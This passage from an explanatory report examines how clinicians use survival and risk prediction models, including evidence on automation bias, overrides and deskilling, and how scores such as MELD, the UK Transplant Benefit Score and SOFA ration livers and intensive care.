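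Most of the clinicians welcomed the idea of seeing a forecast. One oncologist thought it would help explain to families why it was reasonable not to offer chemotherapy. A social worker hoped it would "temper some oncologists' optimism", because doctors who have become close to a patient find it hard to say that no treatments are left. A nurse practitioner described a surgeon who wanted to perform an amputation on a man with little time left to live. An alert might have led the surgeon to call the oncologist first.

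Others had doubts. One oncologist wanted evidence of the model's accuracy before changing any decisions, and another worried that new treatments would make its forecasts outdated. Several feared distressing patients. One oncologist said that patients often come to accept their decline gradually, and added, "I don't want to disturb the peace."

Some of the interviewees expected to refer patients to palliative care sooner if they had the forecast. In the experiment with written cases, however, oncologists accepted the forecast and still made the same referrals, which is a reason to be cautious about the interviewees' expectations. The interviews also suggest why a number might not be enough to change what a doctor does. If a doctor avoids a conversation because it is painful, learning that the patient has a 40% risk of death will not make it less painful.

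### Why a number alone changes so little

Clinicians may ignore the forecast, already know the risk, or see nothing they can do about it. Ignored alerts probably explain part of the REVEAL-HF result, given how many clinicians answered "not sure". But inattention cannot explain the results from the written cases, in which oncologists moved their estimates towards the forecast but did not change their decisions. It is also a weak explanation for SUPPORT, where a nurse was there to follow up the written reports.

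The explanation that doctors already knew the prognosis fits SUPPORT better. Zhong and Lynn, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, note that the doctors' forecasts were on average quite accurate, while patients with cancer generally overestimated their survival. The patients may have needed the information more than the doctors did. Patients who recognised that they had at least a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care.

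Knowing the prognosis is not enough for doctors to provide good care. The doctors in SUPPORT predicted survival well but still wrote many do-not-resuscitate orders only in the last two days of life. In Pennsylvania, conversations became four times as common once clinicians had a list and a reminder on the day of the visit. Some of these clinicians may have learned something new from the list, since oncologists often overestimate survival, while others may have needed only the reminder.

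The trials as a group best fit the explanation that clinicians do little with a predicted risk when no action is attached to it. Alerts without a recommendation had no effect in REVEAL-HF, reminders had a moderate effect in Pennsylvania, and default referrals had a large one in Tennessee. This ordering doesn't prove the explanation, because the trials involved different patients and measured different things. Attitudes to palliative care have also changed since SUPPORT.

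SUPPORT looks like an exception because its nurses were supposed to turn forecasts into better care. The important difference may be that a nurse in SUPPORT could encourage a discussion, but a doctor still had to write the order. In Tennessee, the nurse could phone the patient and book the appointment unless the clinician objected. This default therefore did not require the clinician to act, which seems to be the step at which SUPPORT failed.

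The Tennessee result also suggests that hospitals do not always need a better forecast. A simple points system based on guidelines led to far more palliative care once referrals were automatic. A survival-risk model might choose patients better, but a hospital would have to test both methods with the same default to find out.

When referral is the default, clinicians oversee the model by cancelling referrals they think are wrong. The Tennessee clinicians could cancel any referral and did so for about one patient in ten. For the other patients, the trial did not record whether the clinician agreed with the referral or never read the message. Research staff had checked each patient's record beforehand and removed patients whose scores were wrong. A hospital that copied the default without that check would rely on busy clinicians to find the errors within 48 hours.

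## Whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes

Hospitals usually assume that clinicians will notice and disregard a bad prediction, whether it triggers a referral by default or only informs their decision. Ben Green based his doubts about this on evidence from government, but researchers have also tested the assumption by giving doctors and nurses deliberately faulty predictions.

### What overrides have to achieve

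Supporters of the actuarial view point out that if all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about whether patients will die within six months, 150 of them are wrong, and a clinician reverses 100 of the predictions. The number of errors falls to 130 if 60 of the reversed predictions were wrong, but rises to 190 if only 30 were.

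Even in the second case, the clinician showed some skill at spotting errors. Reversing 100 calls at random would catch about 15 wrong ones, and she caught twice as many. She still did harm because the model was right 85% of the time. If the model had been wrong in 400 of its 1,000 calls, doing twice as well as chance would have meant catching 80 errors and introducing 20. Clinician review is therefore most likely to help when the model is poor. If a hospital buys a better model, the clinicians who override it also need better judgement.

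How often a clinician must be right to improve on the model's list depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that missing a patient who needs a serious illness conversation is three times as bad as holding a needless one. Adding patients to the list is then worthwhile if she is right more than a quarter of the time, but removing them is worthwhile only if she is right more than three-quarters of the time.

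*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of good oversight that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A clinician who accepts all 1,000 of the model's calls gets 850 right without showing this ability, so good results do not prove that clinicians are checking the model's advice.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by cancelling an operation because a model wrongly predicts an early death. A clinician makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, an oncologist might put off a conversation with a visibly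 failing patient because his name is not on the weekly list.

Clinicians can also dismiss sound advice. Parikh and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave their own impressions too much weight relative to accurate AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of difficult diagnostic cases in which doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

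Whether clinicians rely on AI too little or too much seems to depend on the people and the task. In a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, participants relied little on AI overall, and relied on it more when it was right. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. A hospital that only asks its staff whether they trust a tool could easily miss how often they accept its mistakes.

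### Experiments with faulty predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the study's biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

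The ordinary predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, a tool that gave biased predictions in more than about one case in five would make clinicians less accurate on average than they would be without it.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining the prediction by marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced it. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps showed the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have warned the clinicians who saw them, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The explanations may have reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

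Explanations have added little in other imaging research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the further gain was not statistically significant. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation could make a clinician trust a wrong prediction more.

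If clinicians cannot recognise bad predictions, software could hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with the same condition. Some saw all the model's predictions. For others, the software replaced the wrong ones with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong, plus a few with correct predictions that the researchers included to imitate an imperfect filter.

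| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message, but some may still have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease. The filter was also unrealistically good because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, whereas a hospital would have to guess which predictions were wrong.

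Experience gives clinicians some protection against a model's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Part of each gap reflects help from the correct suggestions, so the gaps overstate how much the wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy compared with working unaided.

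A study of ten British breast-screening readers found errors of omission. When the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in practice, and the sample of readers was small.

Teaching clinicians about AI may not be enough for them to catch a model's mistakes. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model on six written cases. Those whose model gave serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model did not. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

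### Why survival predictions are harder to check

All of these experiments concerned diagnosis or treatment, not prognosis. The effects probably differ in size for survival predictions, but doctors are likely to tend to follow wrong advice there too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that the problem is how people use advice when they are uncertain, and doctors are often very uncertain about survival.

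There is also some direct evidence that doctors readily accept forecasts. The oncologists studied by Parikh and colleagues moved their survival estimates towards figures attributed to an algorithm that did not exist. They might have done the same with badly wrong figures, but the study did not test this. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) gives an anecdote, without numbers, in which a team of oncologists and data scientists saw clinicians fully trust a digital twin, a computer model of an individual patient, although the team knew that some of its predictions were wrong.

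A doctor who doubts a model's six-month survival forecast has to wait six months to check it, and by then the patient may be under someone else's care. Radiologists can check a model's suggestion sooner, by looking at the image again or ordering a biopsy that may settle the question within days. Even when the doctor does learn what happened, one patient's outcome is weak evidence about the model. Suppose she is 90% sure that the model's predicted risk of 10% is right for a certain kind of patient, and thinks the true risk is 30% if the model is wrong. If one such patient dies, she should still be 75% sure of the model, because a death is only three times as likely at a risk of 30% as at 10%. A second death would lower her confidence to 50%. If the first patient had lived, it would have risen to 92%.

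Treatment makes the model's mistakes even harder to catch. Good care can save a patient who was correctly flagged as high-risk, which makes the warning look wrong. A mistaken prediction of death can also lead clinicians to limit treatment, and the patient may then die as predicted.

Doctors may miss a model's errors even when they learn each outcome immediately. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient had recovered.

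The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50. In a second experiment with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated it 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct answer for both was 0.

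The doctors' own decisions had kept them from seeing much of the evidence. In the first experiment, a typical doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. A hospital that treats patients according to predicted risk creates the same problem.

The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the patients except the label, so it was reasonable for them to rely on it at first. Real doctors have a patient's history and their own training. But they see outcomes months apart, among hundreds of other cases, and are unlikely to keep count of the model's mistakes.

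### Overrides in routine care

Much of the published data on overrides concerns medication alerts, which warn a doctor about a possible allergy, interaction or wrong dose. In 23 studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. The researchers chose the drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most often, so the relevant share among all alerts may be higher. Clinicians also do not seem to override alerts at random. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode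 64% of 102,887 alerts, including 57% of those for the most severely ill patients and 69% of those for the least ill.

The available figures are even less useful for judging whether clinicians are right to override survival and deterioration scores. In the Korean study of a cardiac arrest model, clinicians reassessed or treated about half of the flagged patients, and in Tennessee they cancelled about one default referral in ten. Neither figure measures how often clinicians were right when they departed from the software.

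False alarms give clinicians a good reason to dismiss these scores. British hospitals use a points score called NEWS2 to detect patients who are getting worse, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that it produces many false positives. Sánchez summarises an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model in which 88% of alerts were false, so a clinician who ignored every alert would have been right about seven times out of eight. Checking every flagged patient is still worthwhile if missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as a needless check.

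The same model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians who trusted it to find every case would have missed most of them, while those who learned to ignore its alerts would at least have kept looking for sepsis themselves.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians who stop making independent judgements may become worse at them, and so less able to catch the model's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced such software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025) reviewed these results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

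The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients examined before and after the change differed in sex and sedation use. The researchers adjusted for such differences where they could. They did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many growths doctors find. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, but this could have been due to chance.

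A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no clear change in either group's skill from before AI to after it.

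Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small lasting loss among the inexperienced doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

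Forecasting survival differs from spotting a growth on a screen, which is a visual skill that doctors use many times a day. Doctors who already forecast poorly have less skill to lose. If doctors leave the forecast to a model, the greater risk may be that they look less carefully for facts the model lacks, such as how much a patient is eating or whether she still gets out of bed.

### Safeguards

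One simple safeguard is to ask clinicians for their own estimate before they see the model's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Estimating first also keeps clinicians in practice and gives the hospital information that an override log lacks.

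Suppose clinicians initially disagree with a model about 40 patients. The model is right about 25 of them, and the clinicians switch to its answer for 20 of those 25. It is wrong about the other 15, and they switch to its answer for 10 of those.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician switches to the model's answer | 20 | 10 |
| Clinician keeps the first answer | 5 | 5 |

An override log would contain only the ten cases in the bottom row. Five of those overrides were right and five were wrong, so the hospital would conclude that its clinicians neither helped nor harmed. The first estimates show that the clinicians initially had the right answer in all 15 cases where the model was wrong, but abandoned it in ten of them. They need help standing by good judgements, and a rule against overrides would make that harder.

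Requiring clinicians to give a first estimate takes time, and they may then cling to that estimate. A hospital could limit the requirement to decisions with serious consequences or to a random sample of patients.

A second safeguard is to state what information the model leaves out. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts death within seven days for patients who have received donor stem cells. It uses 22 laboratory measurements and five other inputs, but leaves out infection status, vital signs and graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's cells attack the patient's body. To test the model on American records that lacked some of the inputs, the researchers filled in average values for three blood measurements and assumed the worst category of donor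 match for every patient.

Those were reasonable choices for research, but a doctor using such a model would need to know about them. A note beside the predicted risk could list the facts the model never uses and the values the software has filled in. The doctor could then order a missing test or consider whether an infection makes the outlook worse. Hospitals should test the wording of such notes, because clinicians in the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed more needed treatments when the software displayed a notice that it was withholding a prediction.

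Many hospitals could also require a reason for each override. In the earlier example, the clinician who reversed 100 calls and was right about 30 raised the number of errors from 150 to 190. If having to give a reason stopped 50 of her mistaken reversals and none of the good ones, the total would fall to 140. But the rule could just as easily discourage good overrides, because clinicians would have to write a paragraph to reject a prediction they could accept with one click. The ethicist Daniel Sokol, whose advice Sánchez reports, wants clinicians to be able to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting it. In a busy clinic, a short list of reasons with a box for any fact the model lacks would be more practical.

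Audits can then show whether the overrides were right, but they need many cases. If 60 of 100 overrides are correct, luck is an unlikely explanation, because guessing would get at least that many right only about 3% of the time, whereas it would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time. Few doctors will override a survival-risk model often enough to be judged individually, so hospitals will usually have to pool results across a department. An audit should also include predictions that clinicians accepted. Even the better clinician in the first example accepted 900 predictions of which 90 were wrong, and a review of overrides alone would miss those errors.

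Hospitals can collect some of this evidence without waiting months by giving clinicians old cases with known outcomes and planting errors in some of the predictions, such as a risk based on another patient's blood test. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberate AI errors as training, and the same exercise would measure how many errors clinicians catch. People who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual, so a hospital should treat the result as an upper limit. If its clinicians catch few of the planted errors, it should not rely on them to catch real ones on a busy ward.

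## Survival scores in the rationing of organs and intensive care

Cancelling a referral to palliative care mainly affects the clinician's own patient, but getting a patient moved up a liver waiting list makes everyone he overtakes wait longer, and one of them may die. The clinician has probably never met those people, so she cannot compare their need with his.

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 50 equally ill patients on a shared list, and 20 livers become available. Each hospital can expect about ten. Doctors at hospital A then win extra points for ten of their patients, who move to the top of the list and get ten of the livers. The other 90 patients compete for the remaining ten, so hospital B can now expect only between five and six, although its patients are as ill as before. If its doctors respond by asking for extra points too, the hospitals end up roughly level again, but the list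 no longer ranks patients by how ill they are.

Inconsistent judgement does more damage when organs and intensive care are rationed than it does in ordinary care. In a queue, the inconsistency that Kahneman and his co-authors call noise also makes a patient's chances depend on which doctor speaks for them. Loyalty to a patient may also bias a doctor, who can describe that patient's suffering truthfully and still be asking for a liver that somebody else needs more.

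### The MELD score and its exceptions

Until 2002, the United States ranked liver transplant candidates by broad categories of urgency, then by waiting time within each category. The categories depended partly on doctors' judgements, such as how much fluid had collected in the abdomen, and partly on whether the patient was in intensive care. A hospital could therefore move patients up the list by admitting them to intensive care. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle a federal lawsuit alleging that its Chicago hospital had done this, though a settlement is not a finding of guilt.

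In February 2002 the country switched to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which estimates the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The original version used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, the INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a MELD score of 16. If the creatinine doubles, the score rises to 23. Scores run from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores are generally offered a liver earlier.

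Russell Wiesner and colleagues tested the MELD score on 3,437 candidates in 2003. Within three months, 1.9% of those with scores below 9 had died, compared with 71.3% of those with scores of 40 or more. MELD's AUC was 0.83, against 0.76 for the score behind the old categories. MELD also made the ranking more consistent between hospitals, regardless of how hard their doctors argued.

The formula itself made women's kidneys look healthier than they were, because women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. A 2023 revision, MELD 3.0, gave women extra points. In a discussion published by HCPLive (2026), specialists said that women's access to transplants improved at first but then fell back to its earlier level relative to men's. They suspect that body size matters more than sex, since surgeons often decline livers that are too big for a small patient.

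MELD also underestimates the risk to some patients because their blood tests do not reflect it. A person with early liver cancer may have nearly normal results, yet the tumour can grow until a transplant would no longer help. Such patients can get an exception score, which replaces the calculated one. UNOS, the non-profit that has long run the American matching system, says the aim is fairer access among patients with similar medical urgency.

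The first exceptions were too generous. In 2002 a patient with a medium-sized liver tumour started with 29 points and gained more every few months. Officials cut the starting score to 24 in 2003 and to 22 in 2005. But David Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that candidates with liver cancer were still less likely than others to die or become too ill for a transplant while they waited, and that the gap was growing. The extra points had helped candidates with liver cancer at the expense of patients who had to get sicker to reach the same score.

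For rarer conditions, doctors had to argue their case before one of 11 regional review boards. *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates* examined 6,533 exception applications from 2005 to 2008. Regions differed significantly in how often their boards denied appeals and in how often applicants received transplants. Some regions may have had weaker applications, but this is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

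A single National Liver Review Board replaced the regional boards in May 2019. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, allows a doctor whose request fails to appeal to the same reviewers, then to an appeals team, and finally to a subcommittee of the national liver committee (OPTN, 2022). The appeals team consists of nine randomly selected board members, according to OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. Random selection makes it harder for a hospital to benefit from sympathetic colleagues nearby.

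Officials also tied most exception scores to the median score at which patients in the area receive transplants. If that median is 28, a typical patient with liver cancer receives a score of 25. A fixed score of 22 would have put the same patient near the front of the waiting list in some areas and far back in others. The area is now based on the donor hospital's location, and OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) announced new medians for every donor hospital.

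It is hard to tell how much fairer the National Liver Review Board made access. In February 2020, nine months after the board started work, OPTN also changed the areas within which it distributes livers. Before-and-after comparisons such as *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* therefore combine the effects of both reforms.

Some inconsistency remains, because a patient listed at two hospitals can win an exception through one and still need a separate decision for the other. At a meeting that OPTN (2025) summarises, one committee member argued that the score should reflect the patient's medical risk and not depend on the hospital or the reviewers. Other members were wary of approving the second request automatically, because the patient's condition might have changed since the first approval.

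Over time, officials have turned many exceptions into rules. UPMC, a hospital system based in Pittsburgh, lists nine diagnoses, including liver cancer and cystic fibrosis, for which patients who meet set criteria now get an exception automatically. OPTN's *Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Stratification Subcommittee Meeting Summary* (2024) records a plan to grade liver-cancer exceptions by the tumour's biology, the patient's risk of dropping off the waiting list and expected survival after a transplant. People who hold the actuarial view should welcome this change, because fixed rules replace case-by-case requests.

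*The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* covers 2,026 children with chronic liver failure who joined the transplant waiting list between 2016 and 2021. Within a week of joining, 403 of them, about one in five, had an exception to their calculated score. Meehl's broken leg was a good reason to depart from a formula partly because it was rare, so a formula that needs correcting this often probably needs changing.

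### The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score

MELD ranks patients by how soon they are likely to die and does not measure how long they would live with a new liver. In March 2018 the UK adopted a national scheme designed to account for both. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need.

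Allen and colleagues built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Together the models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Adding up a patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years gives the number of days they can expect to live in that period. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is a difference between two such figures:

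TBS = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If the patient's team declines, the liver goes to the next patient.

Counting survival only up to five years can change who gets a liver. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 years with. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older one 11. But if only the next five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the 65-year-old gets the liver. The developers chose five years because they had no readily available data on longer survival, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

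Researchers later applied the score to patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, using synthetic data for some of the inputs. The younger and older patients were equally ill according to UKELD, a British measure of liver disease similar to MELD.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
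| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Most recipients survive for five years whatever their age, so predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for young and old patients. The ranking therefore depends mainly on predicted survival without one. Part of the age difference in that prediction may be real, since an older person is more likely to die than a younger one with similar blood results. But the waiting-list data may also exaggerate the difference. If doctors used to find livers quickly for young patients who were getting worse, few of those patients would have died on the list, and a model could underestimate young people's risk of dying while they wait.

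The score also predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who did not have cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues drew attention to this in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). The developers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to different data. Patients listed for cancer may well have had healthier livers on average, but the cancer itself would not have lengthened their lives. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

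A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme began. The problem became widely known only in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, she discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health officials told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned that no doctor could override the score and no one would hear an appeal. She used an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team to find out how the score affected young people.

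One liver specialist exaggerated in telling the newspaper that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes.

Those routes leave some discretion to doctors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. About a quarter used livers from donors who had died after their heart stopped, and the scheme offers such livers to a centre instead of a named patient. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a later review, calls this arrangement "a lifeline" for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often appears before the age of 40. Doctors could use these livers to help patients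 whom the score had disadvantaged, though a patient's chances then depend on what their own centre decides.

Allocation by the score may also have saved lives overall. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it did better than the previous system, but they suspect that the move from regional to national sharing explains part of the gain. The official figures are mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, so the score did not necessarily cause the worse years.

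NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the treatment of cancer. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In a joint statement, seven patient organisations asked for more weight on years of life beyond the fifth and for quality of life to count (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). They quote a patient who had waited more than three years and became too ill to work, a kind of need that a model predicting only survival cannot measure.

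Judging by PSC Support's response in September 2025, the draft report of a national review went further and recommended a simpler score based on need, with no unadjusted use of age. It also recommended standard exception points, a public calculator and a way for patients to appeal. These changes would bring the UK closer to the American system. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had exposed the cancer error, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. Patients may still have to wait, since PSC Support says officials had failed for more than five years to make changes they had already agreed.

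### Ranking COVID-19 patients by the SOFA score

In 2020, American states prepared for a shortage of ventilators and intensive-care beds. Many of their crisis plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), the plans used SOFA to compare patients' expected risk of dying in hospital. Patients with low scores came first because they were more likely to survive. The American liver list uses the opposite order, giving priority to patients with a high predicted risk of death.

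SOFA's designers created it in the 1990s to describe organ failure, and it is a weak guide to which patient will die. Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 675 COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators. Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone. If two such patients needed the last ventilator and only one would survive on it, a rule based on SOFA would choose the wrong patient about four times in ten.

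SOFA also seems to overestimate deaths among Black patients and underestimate them among white patients, according to a study author interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In a simulation, about 81% of the Black patients in lower-priority categories, or 9% of all Black patients, should have been in the top category. The simulation was simple and based on past records, and few hospitals formally rationed ventilators during the pandemic, so it shows what rationing plans would probably have done, not how many people they harmed.

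Creatinine is one likely cause of the racial error in SOFA scores. On average, Black patients have higher creatinine levels than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, so they can get extra points without being sicker. If a plan gives top priority to scores of 5 or less, one extra point moves a patient with a score of 5 into a lower-priority category. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the racial error. In the same study, a score that used more laboratory data was better calibrated and had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SOFA.

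Many plans took the decision away from the treating doctor. An influential 2020 model policy by Douglas White and Bernard Lo gave it to a triage officer, supported by a small team, who was not involved in the patient's care. This keeps a doctor's loyalty to her own patients from disadvantaging others, and spares her from having to decide against someone she is treating. Under the policy, families could appeal an initial refusal only by claiming that the team had miscalculated the score. This prevents persuasive families from getting a relative treated ahead of others, but it also rules out the objection that a correctly calculated score misjudges the patient.

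A triage team doesn't protect patients from a biased score if it applies the score faithfully. With SOFA, every Black patient with a misleading creatinine result loses priority in the same way. Whoever writes the triage plan therefore has to check the score's calibration in each group beforehand. The plan can also avoid relying on differences that the score is too inaccurate to measure, for instance by treating patients with similar scores as tied and drawing lots between them.

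### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Insurers ration care too, though the best-known dispute concerns a tool that does not predict survival. nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled Americans) or their heirs allege that the company used the tool to override doctors and deny care. According to a report by the news site STAT, cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers wanted rehabilitation stays kept within 1% of the tool's forecast. UnitedHealth says that it uses the tool only as a guide. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth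 Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case was still going in September 2026, when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*. These rulings do not establish that the tool caused any wrongful denial. If the alleged target existed, staff had little freedom to depart from the forecast, and laws on insurers' reviews would have to address that problem too.

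### Dividing the decisions

In all three medical systems, the people who wrote the rules made the most important choices. They decided whether to favour patients who will die soonest or those most likely to survive, and whether a young person's later decades should count. Doctors at the bedside should not settle these questions differently for each patient. A post on a BMJ blog points out that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they force people to state their values and how much weight to give each.

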